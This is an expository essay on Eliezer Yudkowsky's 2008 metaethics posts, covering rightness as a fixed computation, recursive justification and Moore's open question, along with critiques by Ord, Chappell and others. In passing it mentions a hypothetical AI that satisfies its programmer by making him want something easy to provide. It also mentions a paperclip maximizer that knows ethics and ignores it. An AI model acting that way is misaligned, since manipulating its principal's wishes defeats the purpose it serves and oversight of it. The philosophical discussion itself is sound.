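# Yudkowsky's 2008 metaethics posts and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

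## What the 2008 posts ask, and why they start from human judgment

In the summer of 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a series of blog posts, known as the metaethics sequence, about what people mean when they call an act right. The main claim is that "right" refers to one fixed and very large computation, which human minds carry out imperfectly. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), under which a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

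Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worked on what he called "Friendly AI", roughly the attempt to build a very capable AI that does good and keeps doing good as it rewrites itself. According to his contributor's page for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he worked on decision theory for agents that change their own source code, and was writing on the blog Overcoming Bias with the aim of turning the material into a book. LessWrong, the community site that now hosts the posts and their comments, dates from 2009.

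The order of the texts matters because each post builds on the earlier ones. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* dates from May 2004. In 2008, *No Universally Compelling Arguments* appeared on 26 June, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* on 8 July, its follow-up *My Kind of Reflection* on 10 July, and *Could Anything Be Right?* on 18 July. Yudkowsky then stated his metaethics in *The Meaning of Right* on 29 July. He followed it with two clarifications, *Morality as Fixed Computation* on 8 August and *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* on 12 August. He wrote the second because readers had not understood what he meant by "computation".

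Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true, rather than of which acts are right. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true; stricter definitions add that they are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Moral relativism is the view that the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group making or judging it. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who grasps that an act is right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes disagreement among philosophers about whether any such link between judgment and motive exists. Many philosophers consider the link part of what sets morality apart from other subjects.

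Most people manage without a theory of this kind, and Yudkowsky tells his readers they can go back to ordinary moral argument once the confusions are cleared up. He needs the theory because he has to make "a physical system outside myself do what's right". In *Could Anything Be Right?* he describes how he once hoped to avoid the problem. In 1999 he believed he knew nothing about morality, not even whether it might require human extinction, and he planned to build a superintelligence that would work out the answer. He had not asked where the machine would get its method. A programmer with no idea what morality is has no reason to think any particular program will output it, even if the program's job is to write a better program.

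### Judging one's reasoning with one's reasoning

Yudkowsky opens *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* with a regress of justification. We expect the Sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen on thousands of previous days, but that is a reason only if we expect the future to be like the past, and that expectation needs a reason too. We can appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, and point to its record of success, but then we need a reason to expect that success to continue. The opening also includes a retort that often goes with this regress, that science rests on unproved assumptions too, so nobody may criticise faith.

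Probability theory does not stop the regress. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. A person who thinks the urn-maker picked the chance of red at random between 0 and 1 should put the probability of red on the next draw at 4/11, by Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws. A person who thinks the urn began with ten red balls and ten white ones should say 7/11, since seven of the eleven remaining balls are red. Both have seen the same draws and follow the same rules, but they bet in opposite directions because they started from different priors, the beliefs they held before seeing the evidence. Yudkowsky adds that there are possible minds whose priors make them expect a thing less the more often it has happened. Such a mind would treat a method's past failures as a reason to keep using it.

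His answer to the regress comes down to five steps:

1. Every belief needs justification, and the rules of reasoning are no exception.
2. The justification of induction and of Occam's razor, followed far enough back, leads to induction and Occam's razor.
3. Nobody can examine these rules from outside their own mind. Even a decision to trust a computer program instead would be one's own decision, made with one's own reasoning.
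4. Leaving out part of one's reasoning makes the examination worse without making it any fairer.
5. So one should examine induction and the razor with everything one has, induction and the razor included, and change whatever fails.

The third step is aimed at an imaginary judge whom Yudkowsky calls the ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness, someone who starts with no assumptions but whom a good enough argument would still convince. He thinks no such student is possible, because a mind without any assumptions, including the habit of inferring B from "A" and "if A then B", could not be persuaded by any argument. The fourth step rests on the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes's maxim that a calculation should use all the information available.

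Yudkowsky therefore insists that he has not stopped at an assumption. He continues to inspect a principle with an intelligence that happens to depend on it, rather than declaring that the principle "must be simply taken." In *My Kind of Reflection* he traces the idea to a design problem. An AI that can rewrite its own code will at some point consider rewriting the part that performs induction, and it will use induction when it does. He argues that anyone who would not want the AI to delete that part should not hold a philosophy that calls induction unjustifiable. He claims no great novelty for this view and notes that a reader had compared it to Bartley's pan-critical rationalism.

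The procedure can change the principles that go into it. Human brains find Thor a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations. People who looked harder at how the world works concluded that the equations are mathematically simpler, and they revised their idea of simplicity to fit. This revision of Occam's razor counts in favour of the fifth step.

Yudkowsky argues that the same procedure would not approve just any belief. He imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one stating that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. We reject the sheet despite its first sentence, because we have no plausible account of how the writing came to match the atom. We do have such an account for our own reasoning, because natural selection would have removed brains that drew hopeless conclusions about their surroundings. He treats "the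 Bible is the word of God, because the Bible says so" in the same way. If the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, its claims about its own origin would deserve consideration. As it is, any reason to doubt the book is also a reason to doubt its claim to be reliable.

So for a human reader the answer is no, and most self-supporting beliefs fail quickly. The backwards mind is a harder case, because it also examines its method with all the reasoning it has and ends up satisfied. Yudkowsky has no argument that would persuade it, and the remark about natural selection helps only someone who already reasons from past to future. The five steps describe how a mind should proceed from its starting point, but they cannot show that the starting point was good. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he jokes that the lesson is not to be "born with a stupid prior".

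Yudkowsky also offers no test for telling good loops from bad ones. In the first essay he relies on common sense. Two days later he suggested that circular logic is a fault within a single level of argument, whereas his loop passes through a higher level, where one reasons about one's reasoning. He also distinguished "Does induction work?" from "Why does induction work?" and said that induction can legitimately be used to answer only the first. He then admitted that he had not formalised the difference. The AI researcher Abram Demski, in a comment on Gordon Seidoh Worley's *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021), thinks Yudkowsky's answer to the regress is correct but doubts that most readers of the essay learn to tell acceptable circles from bad ones. The examples suggest a partial test, which is that a good loop must be able to undermine itself. Yudkowsky writes that he would have to question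 induction if the future stopped resembling the past, while nothing could ever count against the sheet of paper by its own standard. But the backwards mind also passes this test, since a long run of successes would lead it to expect failure.

### The same move in ethics

*The Meaning of Right* contains the same kind of regress. You press a button to pull a string, which flips a switch, which stops a train before it reaches a child on the tracks. You save the child so that the child lives. If someone asks why the child should live, you can add a further purpose, such as that the child may grow up to be a great scientist, but that invites another question. It is also dangerous to stop asking too early. If someone says "you should give me your wallet, because I should have your money" and you ask nothing more, you have been a victim of what Yudkowsky calls a moral mugging.

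His answer is again to start from the judgments one already has and use all of them to examine each one. He had used an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson in *Could Anything Be Right?* to support this approach. Someone who believes that beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers at all, true or false. Similarly, a person who claimed to know nothing about morality could not mean anything by "right". When Yudkowsky's younger self rejected "do whatever Emperor Ming says" as an account of morality, he showed that he knew something about the subject. So one may accept for now that joy is better than sorrow, while remaining open to finding reasons against it later.

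Starting from human judgment doesn't give intuitions special authority. If someone says that interracial marriage disgusts them and that this is their moral intuition, Yudkowsky replies that there is no general rule to obey intuitions. People can argue against an intuition, for instance by saying that such a marriage hurts nobody if both parties consent, and the argument may outweigh the disgust. Evolution has no special authority either. Yudkowsky agrees with people who say that it is a poor guide to morality, even though they make that moral judgment with brains that evolution built.

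The parallel with induction also weakens at that last point. In the first essay, natural selection explained how a brain might come to predict its surroundings fairly well. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that selection also favoured brains that detected what is right, and he could hardly do so, since he denies that morality has any source outside humanity. That leaves the argument about meaning, that without some starting judgments there is no subject to discuss. A commenter on *Could Anything Be Right?* noticed the gap. Yudkowsky had asked what would make a stone tablet reading "Thou shalt murder" a morality, when it offers no justification. The commenter answered that intuitions we find in our DNA look just as arbitrary, since we merely discover them too. Yudkowsky can reply that we recognise reasons in our intuitions and none in the tablet's command. This explains why we would never call the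 command "right", but it leaves open whether our intuitions are any better justified.

### Arguments that would move any mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky gives two reasons for thinking that there is no moral argument that every possible mind would have to accept. The first is that a claim about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less has two to the trillionth chances to be false. This reason is weak because it applies to claims picked at random, and someone who believes in a universal argument did not pick that claim at random. For example, every one of those minds can also be specified in two trillion bits, and this is true however many minds there are. The second reason is better. A mind is a physical system, and its assent to an argument is a physical event, such as a transistor putting out +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical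 system in which the same transistor puts out −3 volts at that moment. Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion "is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds".

The second reason does establish the premise, but it makes the premise rather trivial, since a program that answers "no" to everything is a counterexample. Yudkowsky's two favourite examples are also quite different. A rock accepts no argument about anything, while a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible, may be a first-rate physicist even though no moral argument would move it.

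The premise that no argument persuades every possible mind does not refute moral realism, though some readers thought it did. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a LessWrong post from 2013, points out that the premise holds for every subject. Some possible minds reject the inference from "A" and "if A then B", like the Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue with Achilles, and others have priors that keep them from learning from any evidence. Nobody concludes from this that the age of the Earth is a matter of opinion. It is enough for moral realism that there are moral truths which suitably equipped inquirers could find, as they find truths in mathematics, and this can be so even if some minds would never be persuaded.

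The first commenter under the post saw that the premise settles less than it seems to, because "universally compelling" can mean compelling to anything at all, even rocks, or compelling to any mind that is sane and intelligent enough. The arguments for relativity are probably universal in the second sense, since capable minds of any origin would come to accept something close to it. Moral arguments don't seem to be, because a brilliant paperclip maximizer would go on making paperclips. A realist could reply that the maximizer is defective because it misses moral truths. A more plausible realist reply, which another commenter gave in one line, is that the maximizer knows what is moral and doesn't care. This reply keeps realism and gives up internalism, but it shouldn't reassure an AI designer, because a machine could then discover all of ethics and remain indifferent to it. The premise is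 therefore a strong objection to Yudkowsky's youthful plan to build something very intelligent and let it become virtuous on its own, whether or not realism is true.

The realist still has to explain what "suitably equipped" means beyond "shares our starting judgments". In physics, one can say that a well-equipped inquirer tends to draw true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence, and then check the predictions. A reader of *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* explained why ethics looks harder. If nine in ten calculators gave 1,967 as the answer to 19 times 103, the reader could check by counting pebbles in 103 rows of 19, but the only way to check a moral answer was to consult more calculators.

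## Rightness as a fixed computation

We can't check a moral answer without knowing what question it answers. To identify that question, Yudkowsky asks in *The Meaning of Right* how a human brain comes to label things "right". He treats this as a factual question for cognitive science, separate from the moral question of what is really right, but he expects that answering it will make the moral question easier to think about.

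### From the train tracks to a planning machine

Yudkowsky starts from the idea, which most people take for granted, that rightness passes backward from an outcome to its causes. If you should save the child on the train tracks, you should press the button that sets the rescue going. He asks whether there could be a morality in which we should save the child but not flip the switch, and pull the string but not press the button. Even during the years when he was prepared to doubt that human happiness was good, he never thought to doubt that rightness passes backward in this way. He thinks the pattern holds in duty-based ethics too, because a duty to save the child implies a duty to press the button.

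The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments with a case in which you can press the button only by shooting someone, who will then fall on it. Most people would say you shouldn't, so the rightness of the rescue does not carry over to the shooting. Ord concluded that we have to compare whole courses of action before we know whether we should save the child at all. Yudkowsky replied that wrongness also flows backward, from the shooting, and in this case outweighs the rightness. He explained rules such as "the end doesn't justify the means" as corrections for human bias, since people overestimate how likely they are to achieve their good ends and underestimate the damage done by their means. Ord's description is more general because it allows for someone who thinks the shooting is forbidden in itself, regardless of bias. The rest of the argument works with either description, since it requires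 only some procedure for picking out which acts to do.

Yudkowsky illustrates such a procedure with a simple machine for saving children's lives. The machine has a model of its surroundings and works as follows:

1. It searches forward from the actions open to it and labels every situation it could reach.
2. It searches backward from the outcomes it is meant to bring about, those where the child survives. It marks them "leads-to-child-living" and passes the mark back to any earlier situation that would produce a marked one.
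3. Where the two searches meet, they form a path from an available action to a living child, and the machine carries out the actions on that path.

Suppose that jumping in the air would save the child, so jumping gets the label. Yudkowsky divides this into an empirical fact, that the world is arranged in a certain way, and a logical fact, that the backward search puts the label on jumping when run on a world like that. Neither fact depends on what the machine actually does. If stomping left would also save the child and the machine does that instead, jumping still had the label.

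Unlike this machine, humans can reason about the label itself. A hunter who has found it a good idea to take a waterskin on three hunts may decide that it is a good idea in general, and then needn't work it out again for the next hunt. Yudkowsky suggests that the brain does this by reusing older machinery for reasoning about the properties of objects, such as whether brightly coloured animals tend to be poisonous. The drawback is that rightness then feels like a property of the act, much as electric charge is a property of a particle. Mistaking a feature of one's own mind for a feature of the world is what Yudkowsky calls the mind projection fallacy.

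To show that moral talk need not commit this fallacy, he imagines people who know no arithmetic but whose brains automatically register the remainder when the number of things in a group is divided by 5. A group of 17 objects looks to them like a group of 2, and they have five words for the five ways a group can look. They would be wrong to think that this look is an extra physical ingredient of the group. But it would still be true to say that the 17 objects have the look we would call "remainder 2", and false to say "remainder 3". Statements about a property can therefore be true even if the property is not a basic feature of the world, provided there is a definite way to compute it.

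That proviso matters because division by 5 is a definite procedure whatever anyone's brain is like, whereas it remains to be shown that there is one definite procedure for rightness. Yudkowsky says only that the human computation is stable "more or less". The example works better against the kind of nihilist who finds no tag marked "good" on any physical object and concludes that nothing has value. Yudkowsky compares this to finding no tag and acting as though one had found a tag marked "zero".

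### One place or two

For the machine, "should" stands for leading to the child's survival. For a human being it stands for a much larger computation, which covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice was done, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind if they heard them. A person's present values therefore only approximate the values they would hold after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". This is how Yudkowsky can say that our ancestors were mistaken when they thought they should enslave defeated enemies. People use the computation all day, but nobody can write it all down, because it is too large and because people can't see how their own minds work.

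Yudkowsky then says what kind of function this is. A two-place function takes two inputs. If "sexy" is a two-place word, one has to supply both an admirer and the person admired, and the answer changes with the admirer. One can also fix a particular admirer's taste and treat it as a function in its own right, which takes only the person admired. Anyone can then ask whether somebody meets that standard, including people who don't share it. For morality the two versions look like this:

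- R(person, situation) looks up the person's current standards and applies them to the situation.
- r(situation) applies one particular set of standards and looks nobody up.

Yudkowsky means r when he says "right". Suppose a pill makes me want to kill people and believe that I should. R would look up my altered standards and output that killing is now right. The function r has no step that inspects my brain, so its result is the same as before, and killing remains wrong. I might still kill, but then "something other than morality would be controlling my actions". "Right" works like a person's name, which still refers to the same person when we imagine that their parents had called them something else.

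The pill example fits how people ordinarily talk. Most of us would say that murder would still be wrong even if we came to think it was right, and a theory that equated rightness with our current wishes could not explain why. We learn less from the example about how r was chosen, since my drugged self could call his new standards "right" with equal confidence.

If rightness is a fixed computation, there must be some way to distinguish a pill that changes my values and leads me away from what is right from a good argument that changes them and brings me closer. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky said that he approves of learning a new fact and disapproves of being given a drug, and that these are moral judgments. The computation therefore includes the standard for what may alter it. This fits his practice of examining each principle using all the others, but it means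 that one can't define "right" by first listing the legitimate influences.

### Ord's summary and the two calculators

After rereading *The Meaning of Right*, Ord summarized it as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed, both about the relevant facts and about the best philosophical arguments. Yudkowsky wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* to explain why he rejected this summary. He had come to the problem by thinking about an AI told to do what its programmer wants, which could succeed by making the programmer want something easy to provide.

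Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first is meant to calculate 2 + 3. It can get this wrong, because the answer is 5 whatever appears on the screen. The second is meant to calculate what it will itself display, so any number it displays is correct, whether 5 or 70. He thinks people are like the first calculator. Someone who wonders what they should do is asking how to keep people from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and about a thousand other things. They are not asking "How can I do whatever I want?", and they don't expect a decision to be right just because they made it.

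Ord's summary is less vulnerable to this problem than a plain "do what I want", since people who lack information can be wrong about what they would attempt if they had it. But after taking the pill, I could know every fact and have heard every argument, and still attempt to kill. If we apply the summary to my drugged self, he should kill. We can fix this by tying the summary to the speaker as he actually is now, before any pill. It then gives the same answer as Yudkowsky about the killing.

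Yudkowsky would still object that the repaired summary is about the speaker's own efforts instead of people's lives and happiness. A LessWrong commenter later made a similar point using pi. Finding out what well-informed people would conclude about its trillionth digit may be an excellent way to learn the digit, but "the trillionth digit of pi" does not mean "what such people would conclude".

The comparison works for pi because mathematicians can define pi without mentioning anyone's conclusions, but Yudkowsky can't define "right" that way. His list of questions trails off after a few items, and he can fill in the rest only by pointing to whatever is in people's heads, including their responses to arguments. When he later restated the view as "extrapolated volition", he identified rightness with the result of extrapolating a person's actual decision-making, and added that the result stays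 the same when we imagine the person's brain altered. That is close to the repaired version of Ord's summary, so the disagreement in 2008 was narrower than it appeared. Both men made rightness depend on how a person would respond to facts and arguments, but Yudkowsky insisted that this response determines which question the person is asking and is not what the question is about.

### What arithmetic is meant to explain

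Four days later, in *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, Yudkowsky used multiplication to explain why he had chosen the word "computation". Someone who counts 19 pebbles along one side of a rectangle and 103 along the other can go home and work out that there are 1,957 pebbles, learning something new without looking at them again. Moral thinking can work the same way. A person sees a slave being whipped and thinks nothing of it, then goes home, imagines being the slave, and concludes that slavery is wrong. But someone can have the whole question and still be unable to reach the answer. Yudkowsky's example is a computing machine with 6 internal states and 2 symbols, which he could describe aloud in ten seconds but which runs for about 2.5 × 10^2879 steps before it stops.

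The multiplication analogy also explains why people can expect to agree. If two calculators have the same circuits, we know before either has finished that they will show the same result. Yudkowsky thinks people who consider a moral question separately reach the same conclusion more often than they would by chance, and he takes this as a sign that they are asking similar questions. He concedes that the analogy proves nothing. People who grew up hearing the same stories would also tend to agree, even if they were not all answering the same question.

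Yudkowsky has more trouble with error, and spends longer on it. Suppose a cosmic ray strikes a calculator and it displays 1,959. Every particle in the calculator has still obeyed the laws of physics. We call the result wrong because we took the calculator to be multiplying 19 by 103, and it did something else. We can't define the right answer as the output of a particular calculator, since any calculator might fail. If each has a one in ten chance of error, agreement among a hundred is very good evidence of what 19 times 103 is, but the agreement isn't what makes the answer right. Similarly, Yudkowsky does not treat any one brain, including his own, as the standard for rightness.

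Moral questions usually also depend on the state of the world. If a bomb has a red wire and a green wire, you should cut whichever one disarms it, even if nobody can find out which one that is. Yudkowsky treats the question of what you should do as a computation that takes the world as its input. So a person can be wrong about what to do because they have the facts wrong or because they reason badly from correct facts.

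### Moore's open question

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness can't be defined in terms of natural properties, such as pleasure or what people desire. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be like asking whether pleasant things are pleasant, and anyone who understood the words would see that the question was pointless. But the question isn't pointless, and people argue about it. Moore thought the same was true for every other natural property, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

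Moore's open question argument can be made against Yudkowsky's view, which is a form of moral naturalism in the broad sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* defines that sense as the belief that an adequate account of morality can be wholly consistent with naturalism, and a computation carried out by brains fits this definition. One can therefore ask why the output of this enormous computation should count as good.

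*The Meaning of Right* replies that "that big function" and "right" refer to the same computation. If we could write out in full what each expression stands for, the claim that the function is right would become A = A. As evidence, Yudkowsky points to how such questions feel. Asking why it is right to save a particular child can lead to discoveries about what happened or what follows from it. Asking why happiness is good feels more like asking why 4 = 4, because happiness is already one of the things the function checks for.

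This reply explains why some moral questions seem to have nothing behind them. Moore's argument starts from the opposite impression, that the question is open, which A = A does not explain. Yudkowsky comes closer to explaining it elsewhere in the same post, where he observes that for any single part of rightness, we can think of another part that would override it. For example, it would not be right to save the child if doing so left everyone on Earth unable to love. He argues that we then wrongly infer a further, perfect standard behind all the parts. He later connected this directly with Moore. Every definition short enough to write down leaves something out, so we can always sensibly ask whether what it describes is really good, and we come to think that goodness must be beyond any definition.

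Yudkowsky replies differently in his later account of extrapolated volition, where he no longer expects the identity to be obvious. He says that a person may need to think for a while and consider many arguments before seeing it. Similarly, someone who hasn't done the multiplication can sincerely wonder whether 19 × 103 is 1,957, even though they are the same number. If identities can be hidden in this way, the fact that a question feels open doesn't show that two different things are involved.

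The later reply is the better answer to Moore, because it accepts the impression he started from and denies only what he inferred from it. It also means that Yudkowsky can't establish the identity by asking readers to look at what they mean by "right", since the identity is hidden. He has to argue that the computation preserves most of what people believe about rightness, such as that we can be mistaken about it, that we can find out more by thinking, and that pills don't alter it. The later account takes this approach, which makes the view one of several proposals for making sense of moral talk, and another might do it better.

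### Moved to act, or only to agree

Yudkowsky had included in morality the arguments that "would sway" us. In a comment on *The Meaning of Right*, Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote alongside him on Overcoming Bias, asked what they would sway us to do. If they would move us to act, then morality is what we would want if we had thought everything through. If they would only move us to agree that an act is "moral", without changing what we do, then Yudkowsky still hasn't said what we are agreeing to.

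One commenter doubted that a person could fully accept a complete argument for doing something and still not do it for long, because the mental strain would be severe and the wish to be consistent would probably prevail. Another pointed out that people do make moral judgments without following them. Yudkowsky replied that we need a separate word for the part of our values that is social and that we expect others to share, which "does not always win out in the weighing". People often call that part "morality", but he thought that would be confusing here.

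Yudkowsky uses "right" for the verdict of all our values together, so a person could conclude that the right thing is to put their own project ahead of a social obligation. This brings him nearer to Hanson's first option, but he can't accept it outright, because his drugged self is fully moved to act and is still wrong. His answer to the second option is that someone who agrees that an act is right agrees that it saves lives, makes people happy, and so on, and none of these items contains the word "moral". That works for the items he can name, but he has to consult people's dispositions to find the rest, and then he faces Hanson's choice again. A person might accept every argument for giving away most of their income and never give anything. Their agreement suggests that the computation favours giving, but their behaviour suggests otherwise. Yudkowsky doesn't say in his reply which of the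 two we should use to work out what the computation is.

### Which computation does a brain run?

The philosopher Richard Chappell raised a more basic problem in the comments on *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*. He asked what makes it true that a person is using one computation and sometimes getting it wrong, rather than using a slightly different one and getting it right. The calculator that displays 1,959 may be multiplying badly, or it may be correctly performing some other operation that matches multiplication everywhere else. We can settle the matter for a calculator by asking what its makers intended. But another commenter noted that nobody built human beings to answer moral questions, and that natural selection "designed" them only to copy their genes.

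One of several replies from readers was that the relevant computation is whatever your brain is doing when you try to work out what you should do, since otherwise it is hard to see how you could mean anything by "should". Chappell answered that the same problem arises again, because the physical facts about a brain fit many different computations, depending on which details one leaves out and which responses one counts as malfunctions.

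A second reply was that physical facts never single out one description, and engineers still build bridges that stand using imperfect models. But if two models both predict that a bridge will hold, an engineer can use either. Two descriptions of a person's morality might fit every judgment the person has made and still disagree about a case they have never considered, which is where we would want to know the right answer.

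The third reply proposed a test, on which someone who has miscalculated will correct the mistake once shown it, whereas people using different computations will go on disagreeing. Chappell thought the test failed because its outcome may depend on how the person is corrected. Suppose Bob could be corrected in several ways, each leading him to a different conclusion that he then holds against all further argument. Nothing seems to make one of these conclusions the true output of Bob's morality. The test also makes it impossible to be stubbornly wrong, because once a person stops responding to argument, whatever they believe counts as correct by their own computation.

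Another commenter questioned whether there is a separate moral computation. A program that counts upward by ones prints every prime number, but no part of it is devoted to finding primes. Moral judgments could likewise be an interesting class among our preferences without a separate computation that produces them. This is a smaller problem for Yudkowsky than Chappell's objection, because he already uses "right" for the combined output of all our values.

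Yudkowsky had conceded part of Chappell's point a few days earlier, in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. He wrote that people might settle on different values if they heard the same arguments in a different order, so one can't simply assume that a person's morality has an ideal version. Somebody has to choose how to extrapolate it, and he regarded that choice as a moral guess, open to criticism on moral grounds. This is consistent with how he treats induction, but it doesn't supply the missing fact, because people who start from slightly different values could each approve their own way of extrapolating. The computation is then fixed only where the acceptable ways of extrapolating agree. They probably all agree about saving the child on the tracks, but might not about how much animal suffering should count against human pleasure.

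## Whether the view is relativism, and why readers were confused

If two people's computations can give different answers about animal suffering, each person might seem to be right by their own standards, which sounds like relativism. Yudkowsky's readers raised this worry early. He had told them that morality isn't arbitrary, since nobody can make murder right by wanting to commit it, but also that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind. Many readers could not see how both claims could be true.

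In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Allan Crossman doubted that Yudkowsky had escaped moral relativism. He accepted that whether an act satisfies a particular person's ethical concerns is an objective question. But he saw no objective way to show that one person's concerns are more correct than another's, except by using somebody's concerns as the standard. Another commenter agreed and gave "moral anti-realism" as the technical term.

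Toby Ord applied that term to LessWrong more widely. A post from early 2010, *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, quotes his complaint that many posts on the site presupposed some mixture of anti-realism and complex values. He thought they gave moral realism almost no chance of being true, although 56.3% of philosophers in a survey accepted it or leaned towards it. The post replies that few of those philosophers would accept the kind of realism LessWrong was dismissing, which holds that nearly all intelligent beings, human or not, would come to agree about morality.

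Yudkowsky rejected the charge of relativism. He described his metaethics as "real and objective, just not universal", and added that fixed computations are objective and at least halfway real. One reader defended him by saying that a relativist would find it meaningless to morally judge something as alien as a paperclip maximizer, whereas this reader was happy to call it an abomination. But a relativist of Crossman's kind can also condemn the maximizer, by human standards. Whether the view is relativism depends on whether "right" means the same thing when different people use it.

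### Chappell's reading

Richard Chappell gave the clearest account of the theory in 2011. Luke Muehlhauser had asked other users to explain it to him in *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?* (lukeprog 2011), and Chappell's answer became the highest-rated comment in the thread.

Chappell suggested that Yudkowsky uses "right" as a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every situation we imagine, as a person's name does in Yudkowsky's own example. "The inventor of bifocals" is not one, because it would refer to someone other than Benjamin Franklin if someone else had invented them. Something must also have attached a name to its bearer in the first place, and philosophers call this fixing the reference. Chappell's reading therefore has two parts:

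1. "Right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are goods outside the speaker, such as other people's lives and happiness.
2. It has this meaning because the speaker values X, Y and Z, or would value them after some suitable idealization, which Chappell called "somewhat mysterious".

The speaker's values determine what the word refers to, but the word doesn't refer to those values. Yudkowsky had made this distinction when he objected to Ord's summary.

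Chappell saw three advantages in this. The theory doesn't recommend giving people desires that are easy to satisfy, it fits moral talk better than the simple claim that "right" means "what I want", and it requires nothing outside the natural world. Wei Dai, another LessWrong user, thought the summary left out the computation. On Wei Dai's reading, "right" refers to a process of reconciling our intuitions with one another, and "promotes X, Y and Z" is only the output. Chappell replied that this gives people more room to be mistaken but doesn't change the theory's structure.

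In 2012 Yudkowsky noted that several philosophers had likened his position to rigid designation, but wrote that he didn't see it that way. He seems to have thought that a rigid designator refers to something intrinsically. As a commenter told him, philosophers use the term to describe how words already in use in a language refer when we talk about imagined situations. In that sense, the term does describe how Yudkowsky wants "right" to work.

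On this reading, murder remains wrong after I take the pill because I describe the imagined case in my own language. Chappell pointed out that this reading also implies that my drugged self speaks a slightly different language, in which his statement "murder is right" is true. He and I don't disagree, because we are talking about different things.

Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, from August 2008, compares a paperclip maximizer with a machine that makes pencils. He argues that they disagree about nothing and are "just different optimization processes". When a commenter remarked that he would think any other moral system the best if he held it, Yudkowsky answered that he would think it "frooter", not better, and would be correct. "Frooter" is a made-up word for whatever the new system ranks highest.

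Yudkowsky denies that this apparent symmetry between our position and the maximizer's makes morality arbitrary. He compares morality with the concerns of the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only about whether heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. A heap of five is prime whether or not anyone cares, and in lukeprog's thread he said that the awfulness of a murder is likewise a property of the murder.

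### Two people who still differ after reflection

Chappell objected in 2008 that the theory could not explain disagreement between people. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob's claim is true whenever his morality prohibits abortion, Sally cannot contradict him by reporting that hers allows it.

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky replied that Bob can be wrong about his own morality. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can experience. He may have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. A religious upbringing whose influence he now rejects may still affect, unnoticed, how he weighs the arguments. Or he may think God's word decides what is right, and so accept moral rules he would drop if he understood the world better.

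Sally can therefore tell Bob that he has made a mistake about a question they share. In Yudkowsky's example, both admit that they can't inspect their own moralities closely enough to be sure they share the question, but they agree to talk as if they do until something shows otherwise. If their moralities turn out to differ in a way that no fact or argument could remove, then they were wrong to think they disagreed. Yudkowsky calls it extreme to believe that a fellow human differs from us in this way. He thinks even a psychopath shares our morality if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others.

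The answer covers most everyday arguments about ethics. But Chappell had meant a case in which the two moralities differ, and he replied that Bob and Sally would still disagree. He later compared moral claims with claims about oneself. If one person says "I am tall" and another answers "No, I am not tall", they have not contradicted each other, because "I" refers to a different person each time. But if one says "I ought to have an abortion" and the other answers "No, you ought not to", they have plainly contradicted each other. Chappell thought they would still contradict each other even if both had worked out every consequence of their beliefs.

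One defender, lessdazed, answered that this begs the question, since people could be confused in exactly the way the theory implies. Another user asked what distinguishes a disagreement that nothing could resolve from two people talking past each other. Chappell answers that two people who truly disagree are both trying to match their judgments to a standard outside themselves. Even an alien with quite different values could share that aim, and could be wrong about what the standard requires.

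Chappell also objected that the theory makes people infallible at the deepest level. I may not know what my idealized values are, but if they fix what "right" means, I can know in advance that they are right. Similarly, when a metal bar defined the metre, someone could know without measuring it that the bar was one metre long. Several users correctly replied that we have poor knowledge of our own values and can be wrong about them, but Chappell had already allowed for this. Wei Dai accepted part of the objection because he doubted whether even his extrapolated values would be on the right track. He thought making room for this doubt would mean retreating quite far from Yudkowsky's position.

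Chappell's last objection was that human preferences should play no part in fixing what "right" refers to. A user called komponisto replied that nothing else could fix it, because information about morality exists only in the minds of complex agents. Chappell answered that in that case we should be error theorists, who hold that moral claims aim at something that doesn't exist and are therefore false. When lessdazed mentioned learning as a child that the tooth fairy was his mother, Chappell replied that lessdazed had instead learned that there was no tooth fairy and that his mother had left the coins. Chappell thought that saying morality exists "as a computation" was much like saying the tooth fairy exists as one's mother.

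By this point the two sides disagreed mainly about whether the world contains something close enough to what people mean by "right", and hardly at all about what the world contains. The user orthonormal thought that a standard shared by sane humans would be close enough, because moral argument would still work among them. Chappell thought the standard had to apply to all fully reasonable agents. Each was partly making a claim about how people would use the word if they learned that no such standard exists, and nobody in the thread had evidence about that beyond their own sense of the language.

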